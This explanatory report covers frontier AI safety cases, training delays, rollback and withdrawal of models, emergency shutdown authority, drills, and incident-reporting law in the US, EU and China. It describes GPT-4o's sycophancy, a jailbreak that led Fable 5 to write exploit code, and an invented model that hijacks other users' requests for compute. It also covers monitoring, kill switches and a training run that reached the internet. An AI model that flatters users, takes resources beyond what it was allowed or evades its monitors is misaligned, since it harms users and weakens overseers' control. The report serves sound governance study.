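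By November, OpenAI required every research job that uses a model as an agent to link to an approved safety case. The link is a useful way to enforce the rule because the Control Room already checks each job's authorisation. But the software can confirm only that someone approved the safety case. Reviewers still have to judge whether its argument is sound, and they need enough time to do that well.

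A company can prepare most of a safety case before the run begins, so the process need not add much delay when nothing has gone wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more sceptical of using such judgements to control the pace of development. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, he prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks disputes over whether a model is too risky are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A compute cap would be easier to state precisely, but it would restrict safe research as well as dangerous research.

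### Anthropic's delays and waiting periods

Safety work can also fall behind because model development is too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a follow-up on 30 November, he described what Anthropic was doing and what he wanted the law to require.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve weight security and the model's alignment, and CEO Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal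 systems. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The reassignments matter more than the dates, because six weeks is enough time to test and approve the finished safeguard in the example above only if people use it for that work.

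Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said the setbacks had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News, which notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. According to techtrenches.dev, the pause applies to some newer models until Anthropic improves its classifiers against misuse.

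Such a hold protects the public from misuse, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because companies keep building. The company may lose less of its lead than one would expect, since competitors can't learn from a model they can't use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

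The third measure addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend it substantially.

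A 14-day wait is about half the time version 2.2 allowed for a full assessment, so Anthropic could begin using a model to build its successor before the assessment was complete. A 60-day wait would leave time for the assessment and some repairs, and 90 days would cover a stay as long as METR's.

Lifland estimates how long each wait would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

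By the same method, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much it benefits everyone else.

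In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He considers the waiting period promising but much too short by itself.

### Whether outsiders can check a delay

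The post on techtrenches.dev argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify these delays. Outsiders did not see the original November date and won't see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will check which jobs used the new model or publish a record of them.

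Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. A false statement there could expose the company to legal action, so even the post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus makes the delay more credible, but it doesn't show the original schedule or how much safety work the company completed in the extra time.

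Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence by comparing training plans with the records of when chips began work on the new model. If each research job had an ID, as at OpenAI, they could also check which jobs used the model during its first 14 days. They would still have to judge borderline cases, such as a method that makes a model both easier to monitor and better at coding. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could make that judgement, but the evaluator would need access to the researchers and the details of their work. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not yet given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

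Verification also needs enforcement, because an evaluator who finds that a company broke its 14-day rule can embarrass the company but cannot stop the work. Amodei himself argues that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and he wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk.

Competitors also need the evidence, because a company has less reason to wait if it can't tell whether its rivals are really waiting. OpenAI said in an essay published the same day as Amodei's that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

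## Rollback and withdrawal: what can be undone

Once customers are using a dangerous model, the company can no longer delay its release and has to undo something instead. People use "rollback" to mean restoring earlier weights, restoring an earlier prompt or setting, withdrawing the model, or undoing what the model has already done.

### Four meanings of rollback

To restore earlier weights, a company needs a saved version that it knows is safe, machines to run it on, and a switch that redirects customers' requests to it. It also has to restore the components built for that version. For example, a linear probe trained on the new model may give wrong results on the old one, so the old probe has to be restored too. Engineers should also check what the update fixed, because restoring the old weights can bring back jailbreaks that the update had blocked.

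A prompt or setting is quicker to restore. Developers often put standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. If engineers have a record of the earlier wording, they can restore it without changing the model's weights or the machines it runs on. But because the weights stay the same, any bad tendency that came from training remains in them.

To withdraw a model, a company needs a way to refuse requests everywhere the model runs. Most customers also need a fallback, usually a weaker model that the company has kept running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in serious cases the company can also pull one or more earlier versions, and can bar the model's return until an independent reviewer approves it.

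Rolling back or withdrawing a model does not reverse what it did while it was in use. The company and its customers need logs showing which version acted, when, and on which systems to undo those actions. An engineer can restore a changed file if the system kept the previous copy, and a shop can refund a mistaken charge, but nobody can retrieve a trade secret that a model has emailed to a competitor.

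Logs may also expire before anyone needs them. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its model Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers, according to GitHub (2026), which offers the model in its coding assistant, Copilot. If someone discovered a fault 45 days after it began, Anthropic's records of the first 15 days would be gone. Anthropic keeps no such records for its other models in Copilot, so an investigation of those models would depend on what GitHub and its customers had saved.

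Gradual release makes rollback easier. If only 1 percent of users have the new version, a fault affects fewer people, and everyone else is still on the old version.

| What the company undoes | What it needs beforehand | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A change of weights | A stored version known to be safe, machines to run it, and a switch for traffic | Faults that both versions share |
| A change of prompt or setting | A record of the earlier settings | Tendencies in the weights |
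| The model's availability | A way to block it everywhere it runs, and a fallback | Copies outside the company's control |
| The model's actions | Logs and backups | Leaked information and other permanent effects |

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the explanation to 29 April.

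OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because there were several possible causes, restoring the whole previous version was safer than guessing which change to remove.

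OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. But training on user approval had helped cause the sycophancy, so a trial that measured approval was unlikely to reveal it.

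Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and it reached everyone by Friday. The company monitored the model for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to finish it, to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam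 Altman, wrote on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying ones.

The company therefore took at most about two days to complete the rollback after recognising the problem, but the first users had the faulty version for about five days. Restoring the old version also took far longer than stopping a research job through OpenAI's Control Room, which doesn't require giving hundreds of millions of people a working replacement.

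The release reached everyone before OpenAI had worked out what was wrong. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so holding the release at 5 percent of them until Sunday would have limited exposure to about 25 million people. A slower release would have helped only if the company had been watching for the right signs, since its small trial had already missed the problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even without a precise measurement. It also said it would:

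- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to testers who use a model by hand;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These changes should help OpenAI catch the next fault earlier, but they would not make the rollback faster. Neither account gives a target time for a rollback.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

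The US government, not Anthropic, decided to withdraw Fable 5 from most of its users. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

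According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone. It posted a public notice of the suspension about three and a half hours after the order, judging by the time recorded in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could evidently withdraw a model quickly, but it could not block only the users the order covered.

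The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the reported technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But these were Anthropic's own tests, and because Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials were worried about this technique or about what else it might get the model to do.

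Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was not a good reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, since no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The administration presented the block as temporary. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release as soon as possible.

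Meanwhile, customers could use Anthropic's older models. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot on the day of the order but continued to offer Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Cosmic, which sells website management software, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every customer's agents to Opus 4.8 without downtime. When Fable 5 returned, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers switched them back.

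A fallback also has to handle the extra traffic. Opus 4.8 had elevated errors for about an hour and 40 minutes on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The suspension may not have caused them, because IsDown (2026) lists similar errors in the days before the order. A company can test whether a fallback can handle the load in advance by sending it some of the main model's traffic.

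Access to the models was restored in stages, after daily talks between Anthropic and the government. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as quickly as possible.

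When Fable 5's new classifier stops a request, it tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This made the older model a permanent fallback for one subject, although it was among the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

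Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Agreed ratings could help companies and governments reserve withdrawal for the most dangerous jailbreaks. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

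### Copies outside the developer's control

Anthropic could not complete the suspension alone, because customers also reached the models through other companies' cloud services. A notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to revoke access for all users in all regions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of everyone who hosts a model or has its weights, and require these partners by contract to carry out restrictions. Otherwise, one partner that responds slowly or disputes the order could keep a dangerous model in use.

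*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked shared incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. The plans would have to account for the many companies that may help supply and run one model.

Contracts don't help once a model's weights are public. The developer can remove the download page, but anyone who already has the weights can keep using them and pass them on. Someone who steals the weights can do the same. O'Brien and colleagues also consider a model that spreads copies of itself to other machines, like a computer worm, and expect that its developer would probably have no control over the copies.

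The remaining options are to protect whatever the model could attack and to make the model harder to run at scale. In O'Brien and colleagues' case of the leaked rival model, the company that has shut down its own model obtains a copy of the leaked one and uses it to train better defences. The company restores service once tests confirm that the defences work.

Cloud companies could also help, because anyone who runs a large model for many users will probably rent chips from them. They already know how much computing power each customer uses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest checking the identity of new customers who rent, for instance, more than 1,000 chips for three months, and giving law enforcement a direct line to request a shutdown. This might stop a large harmful service, but not someone who runs a smaller model on their own computer. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore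 has to assume that it can't undo publication.

### When the earlier version has the same fault

Restoring an older model helps only if the fault is new. OpenAI could go back to the previous GPT-4o because one update had made the sycophancy much worse. If the cause had been in the original training, which both versions shared, the rollback might have changed little.

In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model intercepts other users' requests and replaces them with parts of its own task. The company shuts the model down and refuses to restore any earlier version until it knows whether those versions could do the same. This caution is justified because the older models may have had the same tendency without the ability or opportunity to act on it.

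A company should therefore test its fallback for the dangers that might force it to withdraw the main model, and it has to repeat the tests when attackers find new methods. For the most serious faults, the safest fallback may be ordinary software or human staff. Either is much harder to arrange than switching to an older model, and few customers will have one ready unless someone has insisted on it.

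### Code and data that stay in use

A model's output can remain in use long after the model is withdrawn. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-generated code can speed up the spread of vulnerable software. Their experts ranked research into how AI can write more secure code fifth in importance.

Suppose a faulty coding model makes 5,000 changes to a company's software in ten days and puts a subtle security flaw into 2 percent of them. Rolling back the model prevents new flaws but doesn't remove the 100 already in the software. If the company recorded which model wrote each change, it has 5,000 changes to review. If it didn't, and people and other models made another 15,000 changes in the same period, it has to review all 20,000. Some flaws will also be hard to fix because newer code already depends on the changes that contain them.

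A model that writes training data can pass its faults to the model trained on that data. In the experiment on automated repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 has already written training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. If a company later found a fault in the first model, it would have to check whether the second had the same fault. Rolling back the first model would not fix the second, and retraining the second without the suspect data could take weeks.

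Logs cannot retrieve a dangerous answer that someone has already copied. O'Brien and colleagues discuss a user who obtains the design for a new pathogen. If the company closes the account fast enough, it may contain the danger. Once the design has circulated widely, the company can only stop others from getting the same help and leave the rest of the response to health and security agencies.

### Customers who depend on the model

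Companies find it easier to withdraw a model that few people rely on. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it sent offensive messages, and that Meta took down Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to build products on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more products came to depend on it.

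Fable 5 had been available for only three days, yet its loss affected customers of several other companies. Companies now put new models straight into existing products, so customers can depend on them almost immediately.

The suspension also showed that withdrawing a model can reduce security. Users relied on Mythos 5 for defensive work, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that its abrupt removal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Nobody can say how much harm the interruption did, because a flaw that defenders missed during those weeks stays unknown until someone exploits it.

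Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed to secure its own AI. They objected to who controlled the switch, not to its existence. But if customers respond by moving to models with published weights, the next dangerous model may be impossible to withdraw.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle as much as possible with their customers before an emergency. Contracts should allow shutdowns, exempt them from any availability guarantee, and require customers in critical fields to maintain a fallback. A guarantee of 99.9 percent availability allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so without an exemption, even a one-day shutdown would be a serious breach. The developer would then be under pressure to restore the model before it was safe.

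Compensation terms also need to be clear in advance. Individual subscribers might receive credit for lost time, and businesses money for their losses. A developer that knows what a shutdown will cost can budget for it. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that AI companies pool these losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The members would need rules to stop a careless company from making the others pay for its shutdowns.

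A planned fallback may not work in practice. An older model with a smaller context window can't process prompts that exceed its limit, so a product built around long documents might stop working. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies, before switching, to check whether their own policies, promises to customers or industry rules require a review of the replacement. A bank that has to validate every model it uses might need weeks for this review. It can avoid most of the delay by validating the fallback at the same time as the main model.

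### Emergency shutdown in nuclear power and finance

Other industries have automated shutdowns for dangers that develop faster than people can respond. In a nuclear power plant, sensors trigger a reactor shutdown when they detect abnormal conditions. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A rollback that took 24 hours would have come far too late to prevent that loss.

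An automatic shutdown depends on the measurement that triggers it. In the invented case of the model that hijacks other users' requests, the company has a system that blocks most customers when users mark 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. At first, about 15 percent of answers are unrelated to the question, but people see only a tenth of those, because software receives the rest. Even if those people report every bad answer, the figure is 1.5 percent. It reaches 3 percent only when 30 percent of answers are wrong, roughly an hour later. A limit of 1 percent would have stopped the model sooner, but ordinary complaints might also trigger it.

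AI companies also lack some of the conditions that make an emergency stop tolerable in other industries. When a reactor shuts down, other power stations can usually replace its electricity, so customers don't have to change anything. A market-wide trading halt applies to every trader at once. If one AI company shuts down a model while its competitors keep theirs running, it may break its customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault.

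## Who may act, how they rehearse, and what the law requires

Every measure described so far, from a stricter classifier to a full withdrawal, needs someone with the authority to order it. The companies' published frameworks mostly cover who makes planned decisions, such as whether to release a new model. They contain much less about decisions that must be made within the hour.

### Who can give the order

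At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI specifies that its leadership can also decide without them, so the group can't block a decision by delaying its advice. This lets an executive restrict a model quickly in an emergency, but also release one without the group's advice. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, whose decision is final within the group. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

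The framework has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly. The company can ask the group to deal with a report urgently, and the chair is supposed to coordinate any immediate reaction with the leadership. The framework sets no time limit and doesn't specify who decides if the chief executive is unreachable and has designated nobody. The group is also supposed to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is sensible for an ordinary release, but in an emergency the only measure ready may be broad and disruptive.

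These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. In November, OpenAI still described the group and the board's safety committee as part of the process, but it wrote only that its decisions between stages "may be reviewed" with the group.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the assessment in a Risk Report is adequate and what it means for development and release. Internal experts first draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision promptly afterwards.

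Anthropic makes one exception. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. The policy does not require this for a pause, so pausing is procedurally easier than continuing on a doubtful argument.

However, the policy doesn't establish whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a pause alone, at night or against the chief executive's wishes. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, so could presumably hold up a new release by withholding approval, but withdrawing a model that customers already use is a different kind of decision. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic must promptly notify the board if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. But that process starts with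 an investigation, so it is poorly suited to an emergency.

Google DeepMind has relied more on committees. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it assigned corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to approve response plans. Committees are better suited to approving a plan developed over days, such as the one Google DeepMind must prepare when a model reaches an alert threshold, than to ordering that a model be cut off at 3 a.m.

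### On-call staff and automatic stops

The clearest published rule for acting at night is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), not in the company's Preparedness Framework. The paper describes a procedure OpenAI introduced for its research systems after the Hugging Face breach. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, an alert pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

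The rule doesn't require an executive's consent, and it favors caution when there is doubt. It works like a failure-to-rule-out trigger with a deadline. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If everyone meets these targets and the order then takes 35 seconds to apply through the Control Room, the whole process should take about an hour at most.

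Practice fell short of this in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. Staff were reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by roughly two hours.

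OpenAI announced the Control Room in November. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, either a researcher or a monitoring system can use it to stop a job. It should prevent a repeat of the technical failure in September, but it would prevent the confusion only where the monitoring system gives the order, because a person unsure whether to stop a job can hesitate just as long with a better switch. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how many jobs the system has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

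Whether a monitor should act alone depends partly on how quickly people respond. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, h the damage a real breach does per hour, d the hours a person takes to decide, and c the cost of stopping a harmless job. If the person always decides correctly in the end, an immediate automatic stop is better when

p × h × d > (1 − p) × c.

If h is 10 and c is 1, a company whose staff decide within half an hour should let the monitor act alone when p is above about 17 percent. If they take two and a half hours, the threshold falls to about 4 percent. A company with slow responders should therefore let its monitors stop jobs on weaker evidence, at least until its staff respond faster.

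The harm a false stop would do matters just as much. A researcher can usually restart an interrupted job, but withdrawing a model without warning may break thousands of customers' products. Automatic stops are therefore easier to justify in research. For a model in wide use, a company might automate a narrower measure, such as blocking one account, and leave a full withdrawal to a person. Raj reports that OpenAI's systems for serving customers are separate from its research systems and already have their own ways to take models down.

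Companies also need people to act on warning signs that no monitor measures. In April 2025, some testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, but that impression could not have triggered an automatic stop, so they needed someone with the authority to delay the release because of it.

### Drills

Rehearsals can reveal the kind of confusion OpenAI had in September. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an emergency talk through an invented one while an organiser adds complications, such as a chief executive who is on a plane or a cloud company that disputes an order to cut off access. In a live drill, the organiser pages the on-call staff without warning, and they have to actually stop a harmless research job or move some customers' traffic to a fallback model.

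The tabletop exercise is cheap and good at showing where no one has clear authority to act. The live drill also shows how long it takes to answer the alert, decide what to do, apply the measure everywhere the model runs, and restore normal service. A company can compare those times with the buffer it is relying on.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic once included rehearsals in their policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, included safety drills. The list of changes in the 2025 version has an entry beginning "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI says there that it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming and to assessing how well its safeguards work, which it considered more durable.

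In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic promised exercises for incidents such as a severe jailbreak or a theft of model weights. None of the eight governance measures listed in version 3.4 is an exercise. The closest are an internal review of how Anthropic carries out the policy and the outside review of its procedures, but neither would show whether staff could carry out an emergency plan.

OpenAI's reason for the change has some force, because attackers try new methods all the time and constant red-teaming will probably find more weaknesses in a filter than an annual drill. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its research systems, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. It has also tested its monitors on the records of the Hugging Face attack. But these exercises test software, and more red-teaming of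 the monitors would not have revealed the problem in September, when the monitors raised the alarm promptly but the people responding were unsure what should happen next.

The 2025 framework suggests measurements that drills could supply. Its examples of evidence for a safeguard include the time it takes to patch a newly known jailbreak, and whether the people who monitor misuse meet their targets for detecting and acting on it. Records of real incidents can provide some of these numbers, but a company would have to simulate a rare and severe emergency because it has few real cases to learn from.

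OpenAI has a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan, according to the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The plan covers how staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its cause, and the company may hold a retrospective if it thinks one is needed.

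The published outline doesn't name who is in charge, set response times or mention drills. The full plan may cover all three, and both companies may rehearse in private. But neither company's current framework reports the result of a drill, so outsiders can't tell how well their staff would perform.

Governments have also run exercises. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with other agencies and companies. CISA used the lessons from this and a second exercise in a playbook it published in January 2025. The playbook mainly explains how companies can share information about an incident with the government and one another, and is less useful to a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model.

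### Reporting deadlines in Europe and the United States

The law is stricter about reporting an incident to the authorities than about being able to respond to one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with laws in California and New York.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a report | What the developer must have beforehand |
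|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms | A safety framework with tiers of risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow |
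| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow |

Suppose a company discovers an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, the company must report it to California by 6 p.m. on Saturday. The EU's two-day limit ends on Sunday and its five-day limit on Wednesday. Once New York's law takes effect, its deadline will be Monday evening. A company therefore needs somebody on duty over the weekend who can recognise a reportable incident and knows whom to contact.

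Before filing a report, a company has to decide whether the law covers the incident. OpenAI's staff investigate, then check the legal criteria and gather the information the authorities need. A company that decides slowly or judges itself leniently may report late or not at all. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a rule meant to make companies less reluctant to file one.

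Even a prompt report will usually arrive too late to help contain a fast-moving incident. OpenAI's staff are supposed to pause a suspicious job within 30 minutes, while the shortest legal deadline for reporting is 24 hours. Reports are more useful for warning other developers, who may have the same weakness, and for giving the government time to prepare if the danger is spreading.

The EU's code comes closest to requiring preparation before a warning sign appears. A developer's framework must include at least one tier describing capabilities that its current models don't have. The developer must also estimate when it might build a model beyond its highest tier, so that the authorities can plan for it. It must define points, based for example on training compute or the number of users, at which it will run lighter tests. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that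 it meets the AI Act's binding duties.

California requires a developer to describe in its framework the precautions it will take when a model passes a dangerous threshold, and how it will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The response plan can be brief. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under this law and as its public summary under the EU's code, covers incident response in two pages. The California law doesn't require companies to rehearse their plans.

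New York's law has nearly the same text as California's, though it is stricter in places. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeated violations, while California's maximum is $1 million. Either fine is small for a leading AI company, so the threat of bad publicity or further regulation probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues add that a federal executive order of December 2025 does not by itself override the states' laws, because that would generally take an act of Congress.

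### China's four phases

China is extending to AI an emergency system that it already uses for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness;
- monitoring and early warning;
- response and rescue;
- recovery and reconstruction.

In February 2025, a new national emergency plan put AI security on a list of dangers to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and urge companies to prepare before an emergency and assess their response afterwards.

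Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two phases still lack technical content on catastrophic dangers. For many public AI services, China requires an assessment before release, but the assessment focuses on issues such as political content, discrimination and individual rights. A model could pass even if no one had tested whether it can help make a biological weapon.

They propose to fill this gap with the kind of safety framework that Western companies have published. In the prevention phase, each developer would set capability thresholds and decide in advance which safeguards each threshold requires. Developers would also share information about threats, set up direct channels to the authorities and help create common tests of dangerous capabilities. In the monitoring phase, developers would test their models at set intervals, sometimes with trials that measure how much a model helps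 people who already have other tools. They would also watch for suspicious requests, while cloud companies and the authorities would look for signs that a model was copying itself to other machines.

Zhang and colleagues compare their emphasis on the early phases to favoring fire-resistant building codes over fire escapes. For the later phases, they suggest that companies call on outside experts they have vetted in advance, investigate incidents without assigning blame, and hold regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

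In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Chinese framework that offers an example of such thresholds. It sets yellow lines and red lines, with a buffer between them. As a model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight. A model that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release.

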